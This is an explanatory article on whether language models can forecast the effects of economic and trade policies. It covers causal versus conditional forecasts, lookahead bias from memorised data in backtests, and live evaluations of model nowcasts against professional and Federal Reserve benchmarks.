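# Can language models forecast the consequences of economic and trade policies?

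## What does it mean to forecast the consequences of a policy?

Economic policy forecasting means estimating, before a government acts, what a tariff, a tax change or a stimulus payment will do to prices, output, jobs and incomes. Finance ministries, central banks and budget offices do this routinely, using staff economists, survey data and large systems of equations. In the past few years, researchers have started putting the same questions to language models, the AI systems trained on large amounts of text that underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model will produce a fluent answer about almost any policy within seconds. Judging the answer is harder, partly because "what will this tariff do?" can mean three different things.

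Suppose a government is considering a tariff, which is a tax on imports. An investor who wants to know next year's inflation needs a plain forecast, and a good one accounts for the chance that the tariff never happens. A central banker drawing up contingency plans may need a conditional forecast, which predicts an outcome on the assumption that the government adopts a stated policy. The minister who must approve the tariff wants to know what the tariff itself would change, which economists call the policy effect. These numbers can be very different. If inflation would be 4% with the tariff and 3.8% without it, the conditional forecast is 4% and the policy effect is 0.2 percentage points.

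### The outcome nobody sees

Written out, the definition is a subtraction:

Policy effect = Y(policy) − Y(no policy)

Y is the outcome we care about, such as growth next year. Y(policy) is growth if the government adopts the tariff, and Y(no policy) is growth in the same country in the same year if it doesn't. We can observe only one of the two, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Van Buuren's textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient called Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. The new surgery would have killed her after one year, but nobody can observe that outcome because she didn't have the surgery.

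Once next year's statistics are out, anyone can check a plain forecast against them, and a conditional forecast too if its condition came true. But the statistics will never include the policy's effect. Economists have to estimate it, so anyone grading a model's forecast of that effect has to compare it with another estimate.

### A tariff that seems to raise growth

Subtracting a conditional forecast without the policy from one with it can give a wrong estimate of the policy's effect, as a small invented economy shows.

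The economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. The government prefers to introduce tariffs when the economy is strong, so it adopts one with probability 0.8 in the strong state and 0.2 in the weak state. The tariff lowers growth by half a percentage point in either state.

| | Strong economy | Weak economy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without the tariff | 3% | 1% |
| Growth with the tariff | 2.5% | 0.5% |
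| Share of tariff years | 80% | 20% |
| Share of no-tariff years | 20% | 80% |

Expected growth given each decision is then:

- With a tariff: 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1%
- Without a tariff: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4%

The conditional forecasts differ by +0.7 points, but the policy effect is −0.5, so a minister who took the difference as the tariff's effect would get the sign wrong. Both forecasts are still sound. If you know only that the government has adopted a tariff, 2.1% is the best guess, because a government that adopts one probably has a strong economy. Tariff years would have averaged 2.6% without the tariff, which is 1.2 points above other years. The tariff reduces that lead by 0.5 points, leaving 0.7.

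*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, argues that a conditional probability tells you what to expect if you see B happen, which may be quite different from what to expect if you make B happen. The post criticizes futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting markets whose bets count only if the government adopts the policy. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made a similar objection, using a market on whether a Clinton presidency would lead to a nuclear attack on the United States. Whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power affects both the election and the risk of attack, so the market price reflects his effect on the risk as well as Clinton's. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, answers that prices conditional on randomly made decisions solve the problem. That is correct in the invented economy. If the government decided on the tariff by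 coin toss, the economy would be strong in half of tariff years, the two forecasts would be 1.5% and 2.0%, and their difference would be the true effect, −0.5 points. Telling the forecaster whether the economy is strong or weak would work just as well. But real governments don't set tariffs at random, and their reasons are rarely all on record.

The same problem arises in medicine. *From algorithms to action* points out that formulas for predicting how cancer patients will fare assume that doctors will keep choosing treatments as they have in the past, so the formulas can be accurate and still not help doctors decide whether to change a treatment.

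Macroeconomists have long made conditional forecasts, usually by assuming a future path for a variable such as the interest rate and predicting the others from it. In the classic version, any of the shocks in the system may have produced the assumed path, as *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) explains. A "structural scenario" allows only chosen shocks to produce it. Growth differs depending on whether rates rise because demand is booming or because the central bank has tightened policy, and *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs* (2026) shows with real data that attributing a scenario to different shocks changes the predictions. Even a structural scenario may not give the effect of a policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) computes growth and inflation paths under alternative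 central bank announcements, but it calls them only conditional forecasts and does not establish when they would match the counterfactuals of a full economic model.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that turns out wrong because it prompts distancing and vaccination. The paper suggests forecasting conditionally, with a separate prediction of infections for each possible response. Similarly, a warning that a tariff will cause a recession may be the reason the tariff is never imposed.

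### How economists estimate policy effects now

The cleanest way to measure a policy's effect is a randomised experiment. For example, researchers randomly choose some households to receive a cash payment and compare their outcomes with those of households that receive nothing. Because the choice is random, the groups differ on average only in the payment. The average difference in outcomes is the treatment effect, which studies often express in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, a measure of how much the outcome already varies from person to person.

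Governments can't randomise most policies, but circumstances sometimes create something close to an experiment. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), the Nobel Prize's public account of that year's economics award, describes the best-known case. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania didn't. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey with those in eastern Pennsylvania to separate the effect of the wage rise from other changes at the time. They found no effect on the number of employees, though most economists had expected job losses. Such results are credible but narrow. For example, Joshua Angrist and Krueger used birth dates and school-leaving ages to estimate that an extra year of education raised earnings by 9%, but that figure applies only to people who left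 school because the rules let them.

A national tariff leaves no unaffected neighboring state, like Pennsylvania, to use as a comparison. For policies of this size, economists often turn to history, looking for times when the government changed the policy for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. In *What Can History Tell Us About Tariff Shocks?*, Barnichon and Singh (2026) describe a problem that is nearly the reverse of the one in the invented economy. If governments raise tariffs whenever unemployment starts climbing, tariffs will look as if they cause unemployment. The election of 1888 provides a better case. Benjamin Harrison won narrowly, when the economy was neither slumping nor overheating, and his party's protectionism led to the 1890 tariff act, which raised average duties to almost 50%. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tariffs*, den Besten, Känzig and colleagues (2026)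 examined 35 major US tariff changes since 1840 and kept the 21 that did not seem to respond to economic conditions. To trace the effects of tariff changes, Barnichon and Singh use a vector autoregression, a statistical method that relates each economic series to the recent past of all of them and estimates how a sudden change in one affects them all over several years.

Both studies find that tariffs harm the economy. Barnichon and Singh find higher unemployment for up to two years, and den Besten and colleagues find that a one-percentage-point rise in the average tariff lowers output by as much as 0.9%. But the studies disagree about prices. Barnichon and Singh find that inflation fell after tariff increases over 1869–1941. Den Besten and colleagues find that prices rose slightly over nearly the same years, 1866–1945, and that they fell after tariff increases only in the period following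 the Second World War. Barnichon and Singh also co-wrote the second study. If careful researchers with the same archives can't settle whether tariffs raise or lower prices, there is no agreed answer to check a model's forecast against on this point.

Past data also becomes a less reliable guide when a policy changes the rules people live by, because people then change their behaviour too. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The University of Oslo's *Nobel Prize 2011* (2011) credits Thomas Sargent with showing how structural economic models can handle such lasting changes, where households and firms adjust their expectations as they go. These models describe the decisions behind the statistics. Liang (2025) argues in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that this is worth some loss of accuracy, because a policymaker can act on the causes of development,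 which makes knowing them more useful than knowing which countries will escape poverty.

The standard type of model for a whole economy over time is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. "Dynamic" means that it runs forward period by period, "stochastic" that it includes random shocks, and "general equilibrium" that all markets, prices and responses adjust to one another. Its equations describe households deciding how much to work and spend, firms setting prices, and usually a central bank setting interest rates, all based partly on what they expect to happen later. An economist can run the model twice from the same starting point with the same shocks, once with the policy and once without, and subtract one result from the other. This gives both Y(policy) and Y(no policy), only one of which can be observed in the real world, but both results are for an artificial economy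 whose equations may be wrong.

Economists usually model trade across sectors with a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, which leaves out much of the detail about timing but shows in more detail who buys what from whom. *Predicting the ecological outcomes of global consumption* (2020) describes the widely used GTAP system, which then covered 140 countries and 57 commodities. One set of its equations ensures that every agent's receipts and spending balance. The other describes behaviour, such as how far importers switch suppliers when a price rises. When a user adds a steel tariff, the computer finds new prices at which supply again equals demand in every market, including the markets for cars and for steelworkers' labour.

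### Four ways to use a language model

The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask for one directly. Given the question "By how much will a 10% tariff change consumer prices after a year?", the model produces a number and a paragraph of reasons. Its training text contains textbook reasoning about tariffs, records of what happened after past tariffs, and much political argument, and the answer could rest on any of these. The wording of the question also matters. "What will growth be if the government adopts a tariff?" is a request for a conditional forecast, and even a perfect answer would not give the tariff's effect on growth.

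A model that can search the web can use current statistics, the text of the policy and other people's estimates. This is useful to a ministry, but it makes the model's own forecasting ability harder for a researcher to judge, since a good answer may show only that the model found the budget office's report.

A researcher can also ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, firm or official (a simulated respondent), such as a retired tenant on a low income who has just received a $1,000 payment. The researcher repeats this for hundreds of invented people, with and without the payment, and compares the answers. This has the form of an experiment, but the simulated people may not respond as real people would. Medeiros notes in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Natural Language Processing* that an agent in economic theory solves a stated problem under a budget, while a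 language model playing a role generates a likely response, with no budget constraint or equilibrium condition to restrict it. Liang adds that a model's behaviour in one task need not constrain its behaviour in the next, so a good match with known human results is weak evidence about a new situation.

A language model can also operate an economic simulator, which does the calculations. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, connect a small language model to six macroeconomic simulators. At each turn, the model reads the state of the simulated economy and a signal of how economic discussion has shifted, then chooses a policy lever and the size of the change within set limits. The simulator receives only the lever and the number, so the model's eloquence can't affect its calculation of the next period.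 Dubey and colleagues have not yet reported how well the trained system steers the simulated economy, and they warn that any answer depends on the simulator's equations and settings.

### Scoring a forecast

Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Researchers can test a model with a backtest, which asks about events that have already happened, or a live test, which records the forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Backtests are quick and inexpensive, but if the events fall before the cutoff, the model may have seen the results in training. This problem is called lookahead bias, and Medeiros points out that it makes forecasting indistinguishable from remembering.

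The most common score for numerical forecasts is mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. If someone forecasts growth of 2% and 3% for two years and actual growth is 2.5% and 1%, the errors are 0.5 and 2 percentage points, their squares are 0.25 and 4, and the MSE is 2.125, nearly all of it from the second year. A lower MSE is better, but it means little until it is compared with the MSE of a simple baseline, such as the no-change baseline, which assumes that the latest value will persist or that the policy will have no effect. Probability forecasts can also be scored on calibration. For example, about 80% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely should happen.

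Neither score reveals the mistake about the tariff. In the invented economy, a forecaster who predicts 2.1% growth in tariff years and 1.4% in other years gets an MSE of 0.64, the lowest possible without knowing whether the economy is strong or weak. A forecaster who predicts 1.5% and 2.0%, the averages if tariffs were decided by coin toss, gets the policy's effect exactly right but has a worse MSE of 1.0. The forecast "an 80% chance of growth above 2% if there is a tariff, and 20% if there isn't" is perfectly calibrated in this economy, even though the tariff lowers growth every time.

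## Can tests on past data show that a model can forecast?

Economists usually test a forecasting method on past data, which is called backtesting. For example, they might fit an economic model to data up to the end of 2004, record its forecast for 2005, add another quarter of data and repeat. Each forecast uses only earlier data, so a good record is evidence of skill. This doesn't work for a language model, because developers train it once, on text from every year up to its knowledge cutoff. That text may describe the outcomes the model is asked to forecast, a problem called lookahead bias.

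In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, remembers past statistics. They gave it the name of an economic series and a date and asked for the figure. For the 405 months before the cutoff, its answers missed the US unemployment rate by an average of 0.03 percentage points and inflation by 0.04, far closer than any forecaster gets. For the next 17 months, the average errors were 0.26 and 0.38 points. Given a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, GPT-4o also named the exact date 47% of the time for days before the cutoff and 8% of the time for days after it.

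### Why skill and memory look the same

Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is June 2008 and asks whether growth will exceed 2.5% next year. She wants to know what the model would have answered if its developers had trained it in the same way, but only on text written up to June 2008. That model doesn't exist, so she can only observe the answer of a model that was also trained on later text.

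Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that if a model's training text covers an event, its answer about that event can't be used to determine what it would have answered without that knowledge. A correct answer could come from reasoning or recall, and a wrong one could be the model's own error or an imitation of the mistaken forecasts published in 2008, which are also in the training text. Econometricians call such a quantity "not identified", meaning that collecting more answers of the same kind won't help. Training the model further to "forget" later events doesn't solve the problem either, because its answers don't show whether a memory was deleted or only suppressed.

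The proof also rules out concluding from a failed backtest that a model can't forecast. A model playing a forecaster from 2008 may reproduce that forecaster's errors even though its training data contains the answers.

But the proof assumes nothing about how models store and use what they have read, and researchers who are willing to make assumptions can learn more. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, argue that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design, and they work out what a researcher can conclude given a guarantee about the training data. Few commercial models come with such a guarantee, so the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to.

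### Telling a model to forget

The easiest fix to try is instructing the model to ignore everything after a given date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for GDP growth in each quarter since 1990. When they put the instruction only in the system prompt, where developers set standing rules, the model correctly classified growth as above or below 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of those between then and the end of its training data. Its accuracy was 40% for the few quarters after its training data ended.

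The wording of the prompt affects the result a good deal, though. When the user's question repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the other 13 right. That score is much more believable, but for the reason given above, nobody can tell whether it reflects actual forecasting or partly suppressed recall.

Another fix is to mask the names, dates and numbers in a text so that the model can't identify the episode it describes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this to the opening statements of company earnings calls. GPT-4o still named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies overall and in 31% of calls by small ones. It identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, along with the correct quarter and year, from a masked call that mentioned little more than shipping delays, a retail division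 and a change in tax law.

Masking works better on short texts. Given one masked headline about a company in the largest tenth by market value, GPT-4o named the company 7.5% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 1.4% of the time, and always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time. But few policy questions fit in a headline, and a model could probably recognise a major tariff from a description without names, because there have been so few.

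### Blurred memories of GDP

Language models recall some statistics more accurately than others. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without web access. That model is now several generations old, so the pattern of its errors is more informative than their size. For the 2010s, its typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment, 0.15 for consumer price inflation, 1.07 for quarterly GDP growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. The model reproduced the booms and recessions in the last two series but missed most of the quarter-to-quarter swings.

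Claude's errors on GDP follow a pattern. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate and revise it for years, and Claude's answers mixed the first estimate with the revised figure. When Crane and colleagues asked for the fully revised figure, the answers behaved like a weighted average, with 59% of the weight on the revised figure and 41% on the first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, 34% of the weight was still on the revised figure. A forecaster at the time would have had only the first estimate, so a model asked to forecast from that date would be relying partly on data that didn't yet exist.

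Crane and colleagues also checked whether the next quarter's news leaked into the model's estimate for the current one. They told the model to use no later data, then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus the growth predicted in a survey of professional forecasters. If the model followed the instruction, its errors should be unrelated to a surprise that hadn't happened yet. In data since 1990, leaving out 2020, each extra point of surprise growth raised the model's estimate for the quarter before by about 0.16 points. This link appears only after controlling for actual and expected growth, and treating it as evidence of a leak assumes that the professionals used all the information they had. Crane and colleagues call the result preliminary.

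The model also made errors about when agencies release their figures. Crane and colleagues asked it which month's data was the latest available on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. It was usually right about any single indicator, but on 20% of days it cited data that the agency had not yet published for at least one of the 13 indicators.

Despite all this, Claude's backtested forecasts were only about as accurate as the professionals', or somewhat better. Crane and colleagues suggest that leaked data makes the forecasts better while poor recall of the starting point makes them worse, so the two faults partly cancel out. If so, a model can get a believable score even when leaked data has contaminated the test.

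### The same economy in 2030

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, propose a check that works without knowing what a model has memorised. If a model really uses only the statistics in the question, then changing the calendar date should not change its forecast. Their first test goes as follows:

1. Pick a past date, such as 15 May 2005, and give the model the latest US interest rate (3.0%), GDP growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%).
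2. Tell it to ignore everything it has learned about the world after May 2002, three years earlier, and ask for the interest rate in a year's time. Collect 100 answers.
3. Ask again with the same statistics and the same 2002 limit, but say that today is 15 February 2030. Collect another 100 answers.
4. Compare the two sets of forecasts.

For the comparison they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

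D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) is the share of real-date forecasts at or below x, and F₂(x) is the same share for the fake date. If 70% of the real-date forecasts and 20% of the fake-date forecasts are at or below 1%, D is at least 0.5. Shuffling the 200 answers between the two groups thousands of times shows how often chance alone would produce a gap this large.

Eliseev and Seleznev ran the test on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, using three open-weight models from 2025 (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) to forecast interest rates, inflation and growth. Every model failed the test on every variable, even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The gaps were widest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the statistics of November 2008, all three models made lower forecasts with the real date than with a 2030 date, because with the real date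 they usually interpreted the numbers as the start of a recession.

Failing this test doesn't quite prove lookahead bias. Any competent economist knew by November 2008 that there was a financial crisis. The models broke the instruction to ignore everything since 2005, but they could have done so without using knowledge of what happened in 2009. When Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of the answers, they found few explicit references to events after the forecast date. Some models are also mildly sensitive to dates in general. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, varied with the month in the question, though too little to explain the main result.

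The second test moves the information limit up to the forecast date, so the model may use everything known by then. A gap can now also come from what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model backtested on 2008 was trained on detailed accounts of that year, but a model forecasting from today was trained on little or nothing about today. The backtest therefore overstates how well the model can forecast, even if no future data leaks in. All three models failed this test too, and some leaks were explicit. When asked for an inflation forecast as of August 2008, Qwen3 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

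### Asking only for the outcome

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure recall separately for each forecast and then check whether the model does better where recall is stronger. They give the model a company's name and a date, with no news at all, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the software shows the probability it assigns to each. Their measure, lookahead propensity, is:

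LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model gives a definite answer, and a value near 0 means it abstains. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares roughly quadrupled the next day. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" when given only Kodak's name and the date 29 July 2020.

Gao and colleagues describe a contaminated forecast as the honest forecast plus a share of the surprise that later occurred. The share is γL, where L is how strongly the model has memorised the outcome, measured by LAP, and γ is how far such memories feed into its forecasts. The expected MSE is then:

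MSE = (variance of the surprise) × (1 − γL)²

If memory supplies half of the surprise, the measured MSE is only a quarter of what it should be. To find out whether γ is above zero, they estimate this regression:

Outcome = β₁F + β₂LAP + β₃(F × LAP) + error

F is the model's forecast. A positive β₃ means that forecasts predict outcomes more strongly where the model recalls more, which indicates contamination.

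They applied it to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, which Llama rated as good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. Each step up in the rating went with a next-day return that was 0.14 percentage points higher with no recall and 0.30 points higher with full recall. A rise of one standard deviation in LAP strengthened the rating's effect by 32% of its average size. In a second exercise, which used earnings calls to predict company investment, the figure was 12%.

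These results might have a cause other than the model's memory. LAP is highest for heavily reported events, and good news may move prices more on those days. Gao and colleagues respond that β₃ is no longer statistically significant after the cutoff. But LAP is almost zero for every observation in that period, so the data could hardly show an effect even if there were one. Their stronger evidence is that the recall answer alone, which the model gave without seeing any news, predicted returns where LAP was high but not where it was low.

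The test also needs thousands of separate outcomes, with recall that varies among them. Stock returns provide these, but major tariffs don't.

### Cleaner tests and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff. Llama still showed some skill in 2024, after its cutoff. Its headline ratings predicted returns, at 0.44 points per step in the rating, and its readings of earnings calls predicted investment. These are backtests, since the outcomes were known when Gao and colleagues ran them, but the model had not seen the outcomes in training.

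They had 7,568 headlines for 2024, whereas a researcher testing forecasts of monthly inflation has 12 observations a year. Suppose a model gets the direction right in 60% of 17 months, the number available to Lopez-Lira and colleagues. The 95% margin of error is about 23 points either way, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 37%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 83%. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take around 370 months, or 31 years, even if each month were independent of the last. Pooling countries helps less than it seems to, because one oil shock moves inflation in all of them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to studies that lead with a large pre-cutoff backtest and add a small post-cutoff sample as reassurance, since the small sample can't rule out substantial memorisation.

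A model's training cutoff is also somewhat inexact. Eliseev and Seleznev find stated cutoffs vague, so they prefer to count from the model's release date.

Another remedy is to train models only on text published before a given date. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built a series with a new version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024, so that the 2013 version can forecast 2014 and so on. With 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), these are larger than earlier date-limited models such as ChronoGPT. The 2024 version averages 58.1% on seven standard tests of reasoning and comprehension, against 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of the same size. On the harder science questions, the scores are 35.1% and 54.9%. These gaps are large, although Kelly and colleagues say the restriction reduces performance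 very little. Gemma-3-4B is also much smaller than the models a ministry would consult.

Date-limited models are good for measuring the bias. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how versions trained only up to the previous year and the 2024 version judged the same past news. Using the 2024 version raised the return on trades based on those judgments from 28.3 to 33.0 hundredths of a percentage point for one model, and from 5.9 to 9.7 for another. The bias therefore ranged from modest to large even among small models doing the same task. But a backtest of a small model, even one free of this bias, doesn't show how well a much larger model would forecast.

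A live test avoids both problems, since the researcher can use the best model available and even let it search the web. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, a 2026 evaluation of models' nowcasts, collects estimates of major indicators before the official release. Live tests are slow because researchers must wait for the outcomes. GDP provides only four results a year, and if a tariff takes two years to affect employment, the model will probably be obsolete before its forecast can be scored. Live tests are still useful because their results can differ from backtests, as they did for the forecasting system ChatMacro.

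Old documents can still be used to test tasks where hindsight makes no difference. A ministry can use a 2018 tariff schedule to check whether a model extracts the duty on steel correctly, but not whether it would have spotted the main economic risks, because the model's training text shows which risks came true.

A model tested on the effects of a past tariff may remember economists' estimates of those effects from its training text. Asked about the American tariff of 1890, it could repeat Barnichon and Singh's findings without doing any analysis of its own. The same can happen with published experiments, so the economist Eva Vivalt checks for contamination when testing models on them.

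## How well do models forecast inflation, growth and jobs before the figures are published?

The first tests of language models as economic forecasters were backtests, and the results looked good. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici asked Google's PaLM to forecast US inflation as if from dates between 2019 and early 2023. Its mean squared error (MSE) was 3.02, against 5.70 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. But most of that advantage came from forecasts dated 2021, during the inflation surge, and it disappeared when they switched off the randomness in PaLM's answers, which raised its MSE to 5.80. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues gave models the profiles of real survey participants and the data available at the time. The simulated forecasts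 resembled the human ones and were often more accurate at medium and long horizons. The models were also given the previous survey's median forecasts, so some resemblance is to be expected. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024) covers models trained on series of numbers instead of text, despite its title. Only three of the six could compete with a simple formula that predicts a series from its own recent values, and economists' better statistical methods did at least as well as those three. Lookahead bias could have improved the models' results in all of these studies, so live tests are better evidence.

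### An inflation forecast every hour

In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US consumer price inflation for the current month and each of the next twelve. They repeated the question every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025. The model, OpenAI's latest when they set up the experiment, had no internet access. To create a backtest to compare with this live test, in October 2025 they asked the same model the same question with a past date, once for every day from January 2019 to April 2024.

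Alam and colleagues used the daily inflation nowcast of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, one of the US central bank's regional banks, as their benchmark. They took April 2023 as GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge cutoff, though OpenAI has also given December 2023. The table shows the results for the current month.

| | Backtest before cutoff (Jan 2019–Apr 2023) | Backtest after cutoff (May 2023–Apr 2024) | Live test (May 2024–Jun 2025) |
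|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| MSE, Cleveland Fed | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Ratio of the two | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed | 18% | 8% | 15% |

The model's MSE was lowest in the live test, but inflation was much steadier by then, and the Cleveland Fed's MSE fell further. The model's typical error (the square root of the MSE) was about 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the Cleveland Fed. In 7 of the 13 months, the model was wrong about whether inflation would rise or fall, so it did about as well as guessing. With so few months, the exact ratios don't mean much. But the model became less reliable about direction after its cutoff while the Cleveland nowcast did not, so changes in the economy are unlikely to explain the decline.

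Alam and colleagues call the forecasts for later months "stale". In its first answer, on 13 May 2024, the model forecast inflation of 2.9% in May and 3.1% in July, falling to 2.3% by the following spring. Over the next year it kept giving nearly the same path from nearly the same starting level, with the dates moved forward. A flat, plausible curve like this contains no new information about the economy, though it can be mistaken for a good judgment of the trend.

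In the backtest, the same model had seemed much better at anticipating changes in inflation. It predicted a rise when inflation was low in 2020 and a fall when it was high in 2021–2023. At least some of this apparent skill was probably memory of the published figures. Of the forecasts dated May 2021, 17.5% put inflation a year later at 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%.

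A model without internet access doesn't have last month's inflation rate, which might be enough to explain the stale forecasts. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten Bing search results to the question, the forecasts varied more but didn't necessarily become more accurate.

### Four agents that search the web

LiveMacroEval, the live test in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, used newer models as agents that could choose what to search for on the web. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, 235B and 80B. Every hour, each agent estimated sixteen US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, payrolls and home sales. The agents began estimating each month's figures in its last week and continued until the official figure came out. The main results cover figures released between December 2025 and early May 2026.

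The researchers compared the agents with three kinds of forecast. The first is the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists, which is very hard to beat. The second is the nowcasts of GDP, inflation or unemployment published by five regional Federal Reserve banks. The third comes from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates each series from its own past. The researchers made one ARIMA forecast at the start of each period and did not update it.

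Errors in house sales and errors in inflation have different units, so the researchers needed a common scale. They used the stock market, in four steps:

1. Measure the surprise in each release, which is the official figure minus the consensus, divided by the typical size of the consensus's misses for that indicator.
2. Using 2,163 release times from 2010 to 2025, estimate how much a surprise in each indicator moves US share prices between five minutes before the release and thirty minutes after it. Inflation one unit above the consensus lowers them by about 0.11%.
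3. Turn the agent's nowcast into a predicted price move. If its inflation nowcast is one unit above the consensus, the predicted move is −0.11%.
4. Compare the predicted moves with the actual ones.

The LiveMacro Score is then:

Score = (C − A) / (C + A)

A is the sum of the agent's squared errors in predicting the price moves. C is the same sum for the consensus, which always predicts no move because its predicted surprise is always zero. An agent that ties with the consensus scores 0, and a positive score means the agent did better. Indicators that move the market more get more weight, so consumer prices get a third of the total and the unemployment rate gets less than 1%.

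Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the release, so even an agent that knew every official figure in advance would score below the maximum of 1. The same noise pulls bad scores towards zero, which makes a score near zero weaker evidence of a tie than it seems.

Based on each agent's last nowcast before the release, GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie with the consensus. Qwen3-235B scored −0.028 and Claude −0.029, while ARIMA (−0.118) and Qwen3-80B (−0.122) were well behind. With the median nowcast from the day before the release, GPT-5's score falls only to −0.017, but Claude's falls to −0.132, which is worse than ARIMA's.

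### Good on factories, weak on turning points

The two best agents had different strengths:

| Indicators | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and production | +0.057 | −0.001 |
| Demand and inflation | −0.003 | −0.034 |
| Labour market | about 0 | −0.026 |
| Housing | −0.021 | +0.060 |

ARIMA had the worst scores on demand and inflation (−0.188) and on housing (−0.056). On average, the four agents beat the consensus on only four of the sixteen indicators: a survey of manufacturers, industrial production, building permits and sales of existing homes. Retail sales and two measures of consumer prices accounted for 87% of their average shortfall. The agents had little room to improve on the consensus for prices, since it came within 0.1 points of consumer price inflation in four months out of five.

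Ordinary squared errors for the February and March figures give much the same result for growth and inflation, with no agent materially improving on economists' consensus forecast. Every agent predicted the monthly change in payrolls more accurately than the consensus, where economists' errors were large, but only Claude and GPT-5 beat it on the unemployment rate.

The agents did badly when a series changed direction sharply. Retail sales jumped 1.7% in March 2026. Economists had expected 1.4%, but the agents' final nowcasts were between 0.4% and 0.6%. Industrial production fell 0.5% that month, though all four agents and the consensus had predicted growth. In February, orders for durable goods fell 1.4%. Economists had expected a 1.2% fall, but two of the agents predicted a rise. This weakness is a problem for governments because they most need early warning when the economy turns suddenly.

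### A thousand bets on one number

The second score uses Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay $1 if an official figure falls within a given range. Every hour, the researchers placed an imaginary $1 bet on the range that contained the agent's latest nowcast. If a contract costs 25 cents, a winning $1 bet returns $4, so an agent earns the most when it is right about a range that traders thought unlikely.

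Bets on consumer prices made 91.5% when based on the Cleveland Fed's nowcast and 44.2% when based on the Bloomberg consensus. Qwen3-80B made 11.2% and Qwen3-235B made 1.0%, while GPT-5 lost 40.2% and Claude lost 72.0%. The language models did better on first-quarter GDP, where all four made money and three beat the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow, though the New York Fed's forecast beat all four. On unemployment, Claude came first, ahead of the Chicago Fed's forecast, while both Qwen models and the Bloomberg consensus lost every bet.

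That last result is a good reason not to take this score too seriously. The official unemployment rate moves in steps of 0.1 points, so a forecast that misses by one step can lose as much as one that is far off. The number of bets is also misleading. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on GDP in one month's trading, but a single official figure decided all of them. The inflation and unemployment results each depend on two releases.

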